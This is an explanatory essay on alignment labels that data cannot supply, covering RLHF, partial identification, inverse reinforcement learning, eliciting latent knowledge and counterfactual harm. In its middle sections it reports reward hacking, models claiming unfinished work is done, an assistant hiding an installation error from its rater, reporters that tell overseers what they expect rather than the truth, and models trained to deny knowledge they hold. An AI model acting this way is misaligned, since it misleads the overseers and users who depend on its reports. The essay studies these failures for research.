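# Alignment labels that no amount of data can supply

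## What a label is and how one can be missing

In machine learning, a label is the recorded answer, score or verdict that developers use to train or test a system. A street photograph may be labeled "bus", a loan record may note that the borrower repaid, and a chatbot's reply may have a rater's score out of seven. The ground truth is the fact the label is supposed to record, such as whether the picture contains a bus, the borrower repaid or the reply was good. A label can be wrong. For example, a rater may give a bad reply a high score, and a system trained on that score will learn the rater's mistake.

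AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and it needs labels for things like honesty, sound judgment and safety. For some of these, nobody can collect the right label, however much they spend. For example, a user might ask an assistant whether to leave a steady job for an offer from a small company. Such requests are ordinary. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of a sample of a million conversations with the assistant Claude sought personal guidance, and 26% of those concerned work and careers. One failure Anthropic describes is telling a user that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". This is sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with what the user seems to want. It is harder to say what the right answer would have been, or who could write it down.

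### How labels enter training and testing

In supervised training, the oldest method, developers collect questions paired with good answers, such as replies written by careers advisers. These answers are the labels, and developers adjust the model until it gives them a higher probability.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) asks less of people. It trains a model to produce outputs that human raters, or a model of those raters, score highly. Raters see two replies and pick the better one. From many such choices developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives each reply a number $r$. In the usual version, the predicted probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

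$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

so equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means about 88%. The assistant then practises, and training strengthens whatever earns a high $r$. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the method, describes the central difficulty as estimating a hidden reward from noisy preferences.

A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check instead of raters. The check can be a unit test (a small program that runs the model's code on known inputs), an answer key or a proof checker. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual lookup and games as the domains where this works. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, points out that such a check costs almost nothing to run, returns the same score every time and is unaffected by flattery.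 It also acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly has no such check. For example, a program could compare the pension terms of the two jobs but could not tell the user whether to move.

Both kinds of reward are open to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting errors in how the score is assigned, without doing the task better. A learned reward model only approximates the raters, and a model in training tends to find where the approximation fails. Automatic checks also have gaps. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that passing the public unit tests is necessary but not sufficient for a program to be correct, so the tests can expose some bad programs but can't certify a good one. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured the effect of such gaps. It used access rules simple enough for a computer to list every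 minimal set of reasons that justifies each decision, over 124,416 situations, which gave an exact reward for the reasons a model cited. It then trained models on degraded versions of the checker and scored them with the exact one. The models' cited reasons became less sufficient in all ten replication cells, by more than two standard errors in seven of them.

Developers also use labels in testing, when they compare a system's answers with an answer key, but the key may be weaker than it looks. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that people supplied the reference scores for only 15 of the 54 directories in its code-quality benchmark. A model calibrated on human scores supplied the other 39, so a high result on most of the benchmark means agreement with that model.

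Those 39 scores are proxy labels, which developers use in place of labels they cannot collect. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of managers' reviews standing in for job performance. It uses $Y^*$ for the thing people care about and $Y$ for the recorded stand-in, and calls the assumed link between the two a measurement model. Since nobody observes $Y^*$, nobody can learn the link from past data or check it on held-out test data. Even a system that predicted managers' reviews perfectly would not show whether the reviews track performance. For the careers assistant, the obvious $Y$ is the user's thumbs-up at the end of the chat, and $Y^*$ is whether the advice was good for them.

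### Scarce, noisy and unavailable labels

Three problems with labels sound alike but need different remedies. Labels may be scarce, as when the developer has two hundred adviser-written replies and needs twenty thousand, and more money can fix that. Labels may also be noisy, because raters get tired, misread the question or differ in mood. If their errors are independent, averaging reduces the noise, and the mean of 25 raters has a fifth of the random error of one.

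When the label is unavailable, neither remedy helps. With a million more thumbs-up, the developer could measure very precisely how users feel about career advice when the chat ends, but that feeling may mislead. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report two experiments with 1,604 people, who either read AI replies to an invented interpersonal conflict or discussed a real one of their own with an AI model. People who got sycophantic replies were more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies about 9% higher in quality. The size of the effect may not carry over to career advice, but if users there also favor sycophantic replies, more ratings would only measure that bias more precisely.

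People can easily mistake an unavailable label for a noisy one, as a medical study shows. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody will ever know whether they would have recovered under continued treatment, in many cases because doctors withdrew life support and the patient died. Three to five experts reviewed each of these cases and estimated the chance of recovery. When several annotators label one photograph, standard statistical methods treat their answers as noisy readings of a true label. Here the experts may disagree simply because the outcome is unknowable, so Shen and colleagues treat the estimates as records of expert belief.

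They also describe an older shortcut of entering all such patients as bad outcomes. A classifier trained on that table largely learns when doctors tended to stop treatment. The person training it couldn't tell this from the table, since every row has a label.

### Five obstacles

A label can be unavailable for four separate reasons, and a fifth, danger, can come on top of any of them.

| Why the label is missing | In the job-change case | Principle or practice? |
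|---|---|---|
| It arrives too late | The move proves good or bad over years; the next model ships in months | Practice: the fact will exist, and waiting would record it |
| It concerns an action nobody took | The user moved, so how staying would have gone is unknown | Principle for any one person; averages over groups are obtainable |
| No available judge can recognise it | The advice rests on a claim about the new employer's drug research that neither user nor rater can assess | Practice: it depends on the judges and their tools |
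| There is no agreed answer to record | The better job means living far from a parent who needs care | Principle, as long as people differ over values and not over facts |
| Collecting it would be dangerous | Letting an untested assistant urge people in crisis to resign, to see who comes to harm | Practice: the measurement is possible, and the harm rules it out |

The most familiar reason a label is missing is that the outcome comes late. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to talk with GPT-4o for twenty minutes about a problem with health, work or relationships, or about their hobbies as a control. Of those who discussed careers, about 65% later reported following the advice. Two to three weeks after the conversations, well-being was no higher in the advised groups than in the control group. That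 result is useful, but it comes very early for judging career advice, since someone who resigned on the day of the chat might still have been working out their notice.

Waiting longer would not reveal how the other choice would have gone. Experiments can provide part of the answer. The economist Steven Levitt set up a website where undecided people could use a coin toss to help them choose, and they tossed it 2,186 times for the question "Should I quit my job?" *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016) reports that for important decisions, people whose toss came up in favor of a change were more likely to make it and, on average, happier six months later. Levitt cautions that the volunteers were far from representative. Even with a perfect sample, the result would be an average, and only one of the two possible outcomes would be observed for the user the assistant is advising.

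The problem with judges gets worse as models improve. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) pictured AI systems taking on harder and harder tasks while the difficulty of what people can reliably evaluate stays the same. He expected RLHF to start failing at about the point where the tasks become too hard for people to evaluate reliably.

Whether the missing agreement in the fourth row is an obstacle in principle depends partly on one's philosophy. Someone who thinks moral questions have true answers would say that the user either owes it to their parent to stay or doesn't, and that the difficulty is in telling which. The person filling in the label faces much the same problem either way, because competent and well-informed people will reject any answer.

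A label can be missing because the waiting or experiment that would supply it is too dangerous. Luettgau and colleagues did not vary how serious their participants' problems were, and remark that doing so would be ethically very challenging. The same obstacle is central to alignment, where far more is at stake. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) observe in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that developers cannot safely place an advanced system where it could do serious harm just to see whether it misbehaves. Researchers therefore use stand-ins, such as honesty tests and probes of a model's internals, and have to judge how much these reveal about the behaviour they cannot safely observe.

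### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and a moving boundary

Bowkis and colleagues borrow from Leike a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, so competent judges may disagree about the result. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, nearly everyone can recognize a bus, even though hardly anyone could define one precisely. Fuzzy tasks cause trouble when human judgment is systematically flawed, because a rater's approval then no longer indicates a correct answer.

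Being fuzzy is different from having no label. The tone of a reply is fuzzy, yet raters label it well enough. "Will the user still be at the new company in three years?" has a clear criterion but no answer today. Labels are still scarcer for fuzzy work, and this affects how models behave. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt complains that models oversell their work and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger tasks and on those that a program cannot easily check. Tests may miss part of this problem. *benchmarking real work* argues that benchmarks contain too few fuzzy tasks and so might overestimate how well models handle long projects.

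People can label more when they have help. Leike's example is a large body of code written by a model. A reviewer reading it without help will miss subtle bugs. If a second model points to a line and names an input that breaks it, the reviewer can quickly confirm the fault and supply a label they couldn't have supplied before. Proof checkers do something similar for mathematics written in a formal language. For work that is less clear-cut, developers increasingly use what *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls semi-verifiable rewards. A judge model marks each item on a list of criteria as met or unmet, and a weighted combination of the marks becomes the reward.

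Such a list for the careers assistant might include whether it asked about savings, mentioned the notice period, and held back from a confident verdict on a one-sided account. Each item is checkable, or nearly so, but whoever wrote the list is still assuming that a reply which meets every item is good advice. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* includes a related caveat when it compares its training judge with a stronger one, noting that agreement between them does not establish correctness.

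Better checking tools mostly help when the obstacle is recognizing a correct answer. No tool can show how the job a user turned down would have gone, or settle what a grown child owes a parent. Labels can also become harder to obtain. Bowkis and colleagues expect alignment research to become harder to supervise as more capable systems produce work that is harder to evaluate.

### If every ground truth is constructed

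One might object that the whole scheme treats ground truth as something that already exists in the world and only needs to be recorded. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that every ground truth is a human construction, the result of choices about sources, categories, instruments and whose judgment counts. One of their examples is a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. The investigators merged the types into 5, and a new model trained on the coarser map reached 92%. Which map is right depends on its intended use. More data, they argue, may improve performance across contexts but cannot remove the element of choice.

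They are right that someone has to choose what a label measures, and this applies to the careers assistant. Before anyone can ask whether the label for good advice is missing, someone has to decide whether "good" means higher pay, satisfaction after two years or still having a job at all. Agreement may also only reflect who made that decision, so the boundary of the table's row for questions with no agreed answer is less clear than the table suggests.

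Not all labels are missing to the same degree. Suppose everyone agrees to use satisfaction after two years as the label. However carefully they define it, a survey can record it for the job the user took but not for the one they refused.

Another of their examples is a widely used dataset of mushroom descriptions that sorts species into edible and poisonous. Its makers labeled species of unknown edibility as poisonous, which is sensible advice for foragers, but kept no record of which ones they were. Researchers have tested classifiers against those labels ever since, without being able to tell which species are known to be poisonous.

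## Why more data of the same kind does not help

Adding ten thousand mushrooms to that dataset under the same labeling rule would not show which of the doubtful species are really poisonous. Human ratings can fail in the same way. Suppose a developer has a batch of persuasive wrong answers, each resting on a plausible falsehood, and raters approve 30% of them. With 100 ratings, the measured approval rate has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of

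$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{100}} \approx 0.046$$

or 4.6 percentage points. With a million ratings it is about 0.05 points. The estimate settles ever more firmly on 30%, which is how often people approve these answers. The share that is correct is zero throughout.

In practice, raters see a mix of right and wrong answers. Suppose they approve 72% of all answers and 90% of the correct ones. If they also approve 30% of the wrong ones, then 70% of the answers are correct. If they approve 60% of the wrong ones, only 40% are correct. Both cases produce the same 72% approval rate, however many ratings the developer collects. To tell them apart, the developer has to know how often raters approve wrong answers, and can't learn that from the approvals alone.

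Statisticians distinguish estimation from identification. Estimation deals with the random error in a finite sample, which shrinks as the sample grows. Identification deals with what would remain unknown even with an unlimited sample. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind, together with stated assumptions, would narrow it to one value. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, credits the economist Tjalling Koopmans with formalising the distinction in 1949. Koopmans asked what a researcher still could not work out even if they knew the exact probability of every possible observation. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) concludes that identification problems ease only when researchers collect a different and better type of data.

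### Bounds on outcomes nobody saw

Not being identified is a matter of degree. Suppose the developer of the careers assistant asks users, a year later, whether they are happy with their decision. Of those asked, 60% reply, and 70% of the replies are positive. So 42% of all users are certainly happy. The silent 40% could all be miserable or all be delighted, which puts the true share somewhere between 42% and 82%. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, gives the general rule for any event $B$:

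$$P(B \mid \text{seen})\,P(\text{seen}) \;\le\; P(B) \;\le\; P(B \mid \text{seen})\,P(\text{seen}) + P(\text{unseen})$$

The gap between the lower and upper bounds always equals the share of cases whose outcomes nobody observed. Surveying a million users instead of a thousand leaves the gap at 40 percentage points, because the same share of the added users don't reply. In the cardiac arrest study described earlier, bounds of this kind on the recovery rate under continued treatment would be 57 points apart.

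To narrow the range with the same data, the developer has to assume something about the people who did not reply.

| Assumption about users who did not reply | Share of all users who are happy |
|---|---|
| None | 42% to 82% |
| They are no happier than those who replied | 42% to 70% |
| Between 40% and 70% of them are happy | 58% to 70% |
| They are exactly as happy as those who replied | 70% |

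Researchers often make the last assumption, called "missing at random", and report the single number. They cannot use the survey to refute any of these assumptions, since each concerns answers that nobody has. Stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Researchers can instead telephone the people who did not reply. If that cuts the missing share to 10%, the range shrinks to 10 points, and the only assumption needed is that people answer truthfully.

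Many statisticians find such ranges too wide to be worth reporting. William Cochran and two colleagues proposed a related worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954, but Cochran later thought the resulting errors were too large to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) makes the same complaint about worst-case bounds on the effect of a treatment, which often include zero. Manski answers that a wide range honestly reflects what the data support, and that a decision-maker can still act on it, for example by choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss. That advice is reasonable for a health ministry but less helpful for training a model, because the usual methods need one number for each reply.

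### Working out what people want from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning, a central problem in alignment, means learning what people want by watching what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that, for this problem, we can't rely on the assumption that the simplest explanation that fits the data is probably right. The assumption seems mild enough for almost anyone to accept, but Manski knows of no serious foundation for it.

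Armstrong and Mindermann model a person in three parts. A policy $\pi$ specifies what the person would do in every situation. A reward function $R$ gives the value the person places on each action in each situation. A planner $p$ contains all the person's skill, habits and biases, and turns the reward into behaviour, so that $p(R) = \pi$. They assume that the learner already knows $\pi$ perfectly, so further observation can add nothing. The learner's task is to split $\pi$ into a planner and a reward.

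Without assumptions about the planner, any reward at all will fit. Take a user who turned down a job offer. Perhaps they valued security and chose well, or perhaps they wanted the new job and lost their nerve. Both stories predict the same refusal. It is even possible to reverse everything. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with any reward what $p$ would do with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

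A person who competently pursues what they like behaves exactly like a person who hates all of it and is perfectly bad at avoiding it. A system that mistook a user of the first kind for the second and tried to help would always work against them.

Most people would dismiss the reversed story as contrived, and a preference for simplicity ought to do the same. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward. The reversed pair needs only two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original. Three absurd pairs may be simpler still:

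- a person who wants nothing and mechanically carries out $\pi$;
- a person who gets a reward for whatever action $\pi$ prescribes, and always takes the action that pays most at once;
- the same person with planner and reward both reversed.

Each of these takes little more than a copy of $\pi$ and a line or two of code. Any pair that fits can be run to produce $\pi$, so none can be much shorter than these. A description that people would recognise as accurate has to include much more, such as a planner that gets the details of human bias right. In one cited experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

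Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs about the absurd and reversed pairs assume a reasonable programming language, because in a specially rigged one the right answer could be the shortest program. They conjecture, with supporting arguments, that the right answer is much more complex. The reversed pair is a problem whether or not that conjecture is true. They also apply an earlier theorem to show how badly a system could do without knowing the right reward. Whatever the system does, some reward that fits the behaviour makes its regret, meaning its shortfall from the best it could have done, at least half of the largest regret possible.

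One objection is that people infer each other's wishes every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions about which wishes are likely and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody gets them from observation alone. A developer could build such assumptions into a system, which could then use data to infer what people want.

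### Assuming that people are roughly rational

The usual assumption of this kind is Boltzmann rationality, under which people make mistakes but choose better options more often, especially when the difference is large. The previous section's formula for raters' preferences applies this assumption to two replies. The assumption rules out the reversed person, who reliably picks the worst option.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what unlimited data would still leave open once a learner makes assumptions like this one. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Adding five points to every reply's score changes no predicted preference, as only the difference between two scores enters the formula, and it doesn't change which reply is best. Tasks with several steps allow another harmless change,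 called potential shaping:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here action $a$ leads from situation $s$ to situation $s'$, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The new reward adds a bonus $\Phi$ on entering a situation and subtracts it on leaving. Along any path the bonuses cancel, apart from a term fixed by the starting point, so the best course of action stays the same. Economists reached a similar result for observed choices in 2002, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that the result holds however rich the data are.

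Ambiguity can do damage when circumstances change. Suppose that asking for a transfer at work leads, with equal chances, to more money or to shorter hours. One employee values the money at 10 and the hours at 0, and another values the money at 0 and the hours at 10. Both expect 5 from asking, so they ask equally often, and we can't tell them apart from any record of their requests. Then the company changes its rules, and nine requests in ten lead to more money. Asking is now worth 9 to the employee who wants money and 1 to the one who wants time. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action's outcomes have different odds in training and in use, a reward learned from behaviour can fit all the training data and still imply any value for that action. The proof relies on rewards that depend on where an action leads as well as on the action itself.

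In this example, the remedy is to ask the employees which outcome they prefer. Skalse and colleagues find that, under the rationality assumption, unlimited comparisons between short fragments of behaviour determine the reward for everything that can happen in the training environment. This works better if raters make mistakes, because how often they choose A over B, say 88% of the time, shows how much better they think A is. If they always choose A, their choices reveal only the order.

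A small change in the question raters are asked can also be enough. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies reward models that let the amount of disagreement vary from reply to reply. For these models, comparisons alone cannot determine even the scale of the scores. Also asking raters whether individual replies meet each of two fixed standards determines both the scores and the amount of disagreement. The scores still reflect raters' opinions of the replies, so the extra question would not help with the persuasive wrong answers.

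Inferring a person's reward from their choices requires a nearly correct model of how they choose. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in this model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that the standard models are not robust even to a wrong guess about how heavily a person discounts the future. A worker who stays in a job out of impatience could therefore be mistaken for one who loves it. These proofs show how large the errors can get but do not establish how large they usually are.

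### Raters who see only part of the work

Even perfectly rational raters can reward the wrong thing if some of the work is hidden from them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI assistant that installs software while a person reads the log. The installation fails, and the assistant can either leave the error message in the log or send it somewhere the person will not look.

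Suppose, for example, that a working installation is worth 10 and a failed one 0, and that a rater who sees a clean log thinks success is 80% likely. The rater then values the clean log at 8 and the log with the error at 0, although both installations failed. Lang and colleagues prove that in such settings, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons favors the policy that looks best given what raters believe. If that policy is not actually the best, it makes its results look better than they are, spends effort on making a good impression, or both.

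Lang and colleagues propose modeling the rater's beliefs as well. If the developer knows that a rater who sees a clean log believes there is an 80% chance of success, the developer can treat the rating of 8 as a weighted average of the values for success and hidden failure, and try to work out those values. Sometimes this recovers the true values. Here it does not, because one average cannot determine two unknowns. Values of 10 for success and 0 for a hidden failure give 8, but so do values of 5 and 20. Lang and colleagues show that the remaining ambiguity can be large enough to allow arbitrarily bad results, though modeling beliefs did improve performance in their small experiments. The method also requires knowing what raters believe about things they did not see.

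### The vault and the diamond

It would be easier if the assistant told the rater that the installation had failed. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to do that. Their problem, usually shortened to ELK, concerns an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system's predictor takes a plan of action and predicts what the camera will show. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out plans whose footage they like.

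Many plans are too complicated for people to follow. Such a plan might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows one. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must in some sense register the tampering. So Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a second output that draws on the predictor's internal workings and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly when people can't be sure.

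Two very different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's inferences into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person who saw the footage would believe and outputs that as its answer.

| | Diamond safe | Theft visible on camera | Theft hidden by tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth: is the diamond there? | Yes | No | No |
| Direct translator | Yes | No | No |
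| Human simulator | Yes | No | Yes |
| Label a person would give | Yes | No | Yes |

Both reporters match every label on the cases people can judge, so a million more such cases would not distinguish between them. They differ only on the hidden thefts, where the human label is wrong and matches the simulator's answer. Adding those cases to the training data would therefore favor the simulator. A few careless labels among the easy cases would have a similar effect, since the simulator can learn to copy the errors.

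More cameras would reveal some hidden thefts. Christiano and colleagues favor having many sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a capable enough planner might fool them all, and because owners would be adding cameras to protect the diamond from their own security system. They also considered a series of richer datasets and of extra training penalties meant to favor the translator, and judged them all insufficient. They deliberately set a severe standard, rejecting any method that failed on even one conceivable model, and said it was not obvious which reporter ordinary training would find.

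Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the argument into a theorem. They consider agents that earn the highest possible training reward, and training methods that do not favor any of these agents over the others. If the evaluator would ever err on cases outside the training set, such a method may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator, even if every evaluation in training was correct. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that earns the highest possible reward simulates the evaluator. The first result establishes only a possibility, and neither applies directly to real models, which never learn their training reward perfectly. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers represent the world with the same variables, which sets aside a further difficulty that Christiano and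 colleagues took seriously. The theorem still shows that a solution would have to make training favor honest agents for some reason other than their answers.

### Attempts to favor the honest reporter

That reason might be the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that translation would come more naturally, since the predictor has already done the difficult computation. But a model trained on human writing has had plenty of practice at predicting what people believe.

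The relevant experiments use probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. The best-known test, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), used models trained to give wrong answers. According to the summary in *Split Personality Training* (2026), probes could recover the right answers even when the models' outputs were wrong. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained with limited supervision carry over reasonably well to other tasks. This is encouraging, because it means a model's activations can contain a correct answer that its output does not. But the researchers could score these probes only because they had the right answers. A probe that tracked what well-informed people believe would do about as well on such questions, but would fail on the hidden theft.

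Regularisers, which are extra terms in the training reward, can be added to create the preference deliberately. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gave an honourable mention to the idea of rewarding reporters that are sensitive to what is really happening. If two worlds produce identical footage but only one contains the diamond, the human simulator has to give the same answer for both, while the translator does not. But a reporter could also earn the reward by varying its answers with some other hidden fact. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead tells the model during training how good the oversight of each example is, and in deployment asks for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. This would make the model's tendency to simulate evaluators useful, if the model extrapolates correctly beyond the best evaluator it was trained with.

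Researchers have done more testing of tools that read a model's internals. An activation oracle, described in *Activation Oracles* (2025), is a language model trained to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them in plain English. In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so nobody has to label what an activation means.

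Researchers usually test elicitation methods by planting a secret in a model and checking whether a method can recover it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), the secret was a word that the model would describe but never say, and methods with and without access to the model's internals both recovered it. A larger study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One family wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. In every setting, the most effective techniques needed no access to internals and relied on writing the first words of the model's reply and letting it continue.

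It may have been unusually easy to elicit knowledge from those models. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke (2026) argues that existing test models fall short of the real problem. Finke trained new ones to find flaws in software but withhold an answer when they predict that the overseer does not know it, and to cooperate otherwise. The strongest resisted elicitation substantially better than earlier test models while keeping its advantage in knowledge.

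The reading tools also have faults. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites findings that some benchmarks for them can be solved from the conversation transcript alone, and that the tools' outputs often reflect information held in the tools rather than in the monitored model. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) finds that an oracle's written confidence gives almost no information about whether its answer is right. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can leave an oracle unable to detect particular concepts, which is a problem for a tool meant to find hidden ones.

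Newer tests try to check that the knowledge is hidden. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays by writers from nine native-language backgrounds and tests whether descriptions of a model's activations reveal the writer's native language. As a check, the researchers also asked the model directly for the writer's native language, in 32 phrasings, once with the essay and once with only the descriptions.

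## Counterfactual outcomes

The researchers in that test could check the descriptions because they knew each writer's native language, but nobody has a record of how an untaken choice would have turned out. Statisticians have worked on this problem for about a century, mostly for use in medicine, farming and economics, and can say quite precisely how much of the missing information data can recover.

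Suppose the careers assistant sometimes advises users with a job offer to speak to a future colleague before they decide. A year later, the developer asks these users whether they are satisfied with their jobs. Each user has two potential outcomes, both defined whether or not the assistant gave the advice. $Y(1)$ is whether the user would be satisfied with the advice, and $Y(0)$ is whether they would be satisfied without it. The effect of the advice on a user is the difference between the two.

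| User | Got the advice? | Satisfied with the advice, $Y(1)$ | Satisfied without it, $Y(0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | |
| Ben | Yes | No | |
| Chloe | No | | Yes |
| Dev | No | | No |

Every row has one blank, so the developer can't work out the effect for any of the four users. Paul Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Adding more users wouldn't fill these blanks, and each new row would have one too.

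Holland described two ways around the problem. One is to assume that the thing under study stays the same between trials, or that two things are alike. To learn what a switch does to a lamp, we turn it on and off and assume that the first flick left the lamp unchanged. That assumption is reasonable for a lamp but poor for Ana, who can't make the same decision twice. The other way is to estimate the average effect across a group instead of the effect on each individual.

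### From averages to individuals

In a randomised trial, something like a coin toss decides who gets the advice. The two groups then differ only by chance in everything else, including how their members would have fared without advice. The success rate in the advised group estimates the average of $Y(1)$ over all users, and the rate in the other group estimates the average of $Y(0)$. The average of the differences equals the difference between the averages, so the developer can estimate the average effect by subtracting one rate from the other, without knowing the effect on any individual user. This assumes that advice to one user doesn't change another's outcome, an assumption that would fail if Ana and Chloe were competing for the same post.

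Suppose that in a trial, 60% of users who get the advice are satisfied, compared with 40% of those who don't. This isn't enough to work out how many users the advice helped. A user might be satisfied either way, only with the advice, only without it, or not at all, and very different mixtures of these four kinds of user would produce the same percentages. For example, the advice could have helped 20% of users and harmed none, or helped 60% and harmed 40%.

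| Kind of user | With advice | Without advice | Share, if the advice hurts nobody | Share, at the other extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | 20% | 60% |
| Hurt | Dissatisfied | Satisfied | 0% | 40% |
| Content regardless | Satisfied | Satisfied | 40% | 0% |
| Unhappy regardless | Dissatisfied | Dissatisfied | 40% | 0% |

In each of the last two columns, 60% of users are satisfied with the advice and 40% without it. In *Probabilities of Causation* (2000), Jin Tian and Judea Pearl worked out the limits on what can be inferred from such data. They call the share of helped users the probability of necessity and sufficiency, or PNS. The advice was sufficient for these users because they are satisfied with it, and necessary because they wouldn't have been satisfied without it.

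The limits follow from adding up the table. Everyone who is helped is satisfied with the advice, so the share can't exceed 60%. Everyone who is helped would also be dissatisfied without it, which again gives at most 60%. The users who are content regardless count equally in both success rates, so the 20-point gap between the rates must equal the share helped minus the share hurt. At least 20% are therefore helped. Writing $p_1$ for the success rate with the advice and $p_0$ for the rate without it, we get

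$$\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0) \;\le\; \text{PNS} \;\le\; \min(p_1,\; 1 - p_0)$$

A larger trial would measure the 60% and 40% rates more precisely, but it would not narrow the 20% to 60% range for the PNS. If we assume that the advice never hurts anyone, which Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, the PNS is exactly 20%. This assumption might be plausible for a vaccine, but it is hard to defend for career advice, since a colleague's bad mood could put someone off a job they would have loved.

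The range is also wide for a single user such as Ana, who got the advice and is satisfied. Among users like her, the share who would have been dissatisfied without it is between a third (20 out of 60) and all (60 out of 60). The developer could narrow this range by running the trial within smaller groups, such as nurses over fifty. If everyone in a group who got the advice was satisfied and everyone who didn't was dissatisfied, the share for that group would be known exactly, but few outcomes people care about are that predictable.

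Tian and Pearl also show that records of people who chose their own treatment can help determine whether it caused a particular death. In a lawsuit they invented, a man chose to take a drug for a symptom and died. In a clinical trial, 16 of 1,000 people assigned to take the drug died, as did 14 of 1,000 assigned to go without. This difference is too small to make the drug the likely cause of any particular death. But among 2,000 people who chose for themselves, 2 of the 1,000 takers and 28 of the 1,000 non-takers died. At the trial's death rate, about 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if none had taken the drug. The non-takers already account for 28 deaths, so neither of the two takers would have died without it. Sampling error aside, and provided the trial drew on the same population, the drug caused the man's death.

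### Counterfactual harm

The "hurt" row of the table matters to anyone who wants an AI system to avoid harm. *Counterfactual Harm* (Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson, 2022) defines an action's harm as how much better off the person would have been under a default action, given what actually happened to them. The harm is zero if they would not have been better off. If the default is to give no advice and only satisfaction matters, the expected harm is the share of users who are hurt, which is the PNS minus 20 points.

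In one example, half of the patients with a disease die if untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. Both treatments save 80% of patients, so a system that compares only survival rates would rate them equally. But half of those killed by the second treatment would have lived without it, so it harms 10% of all patients, while the first treatment harms none.

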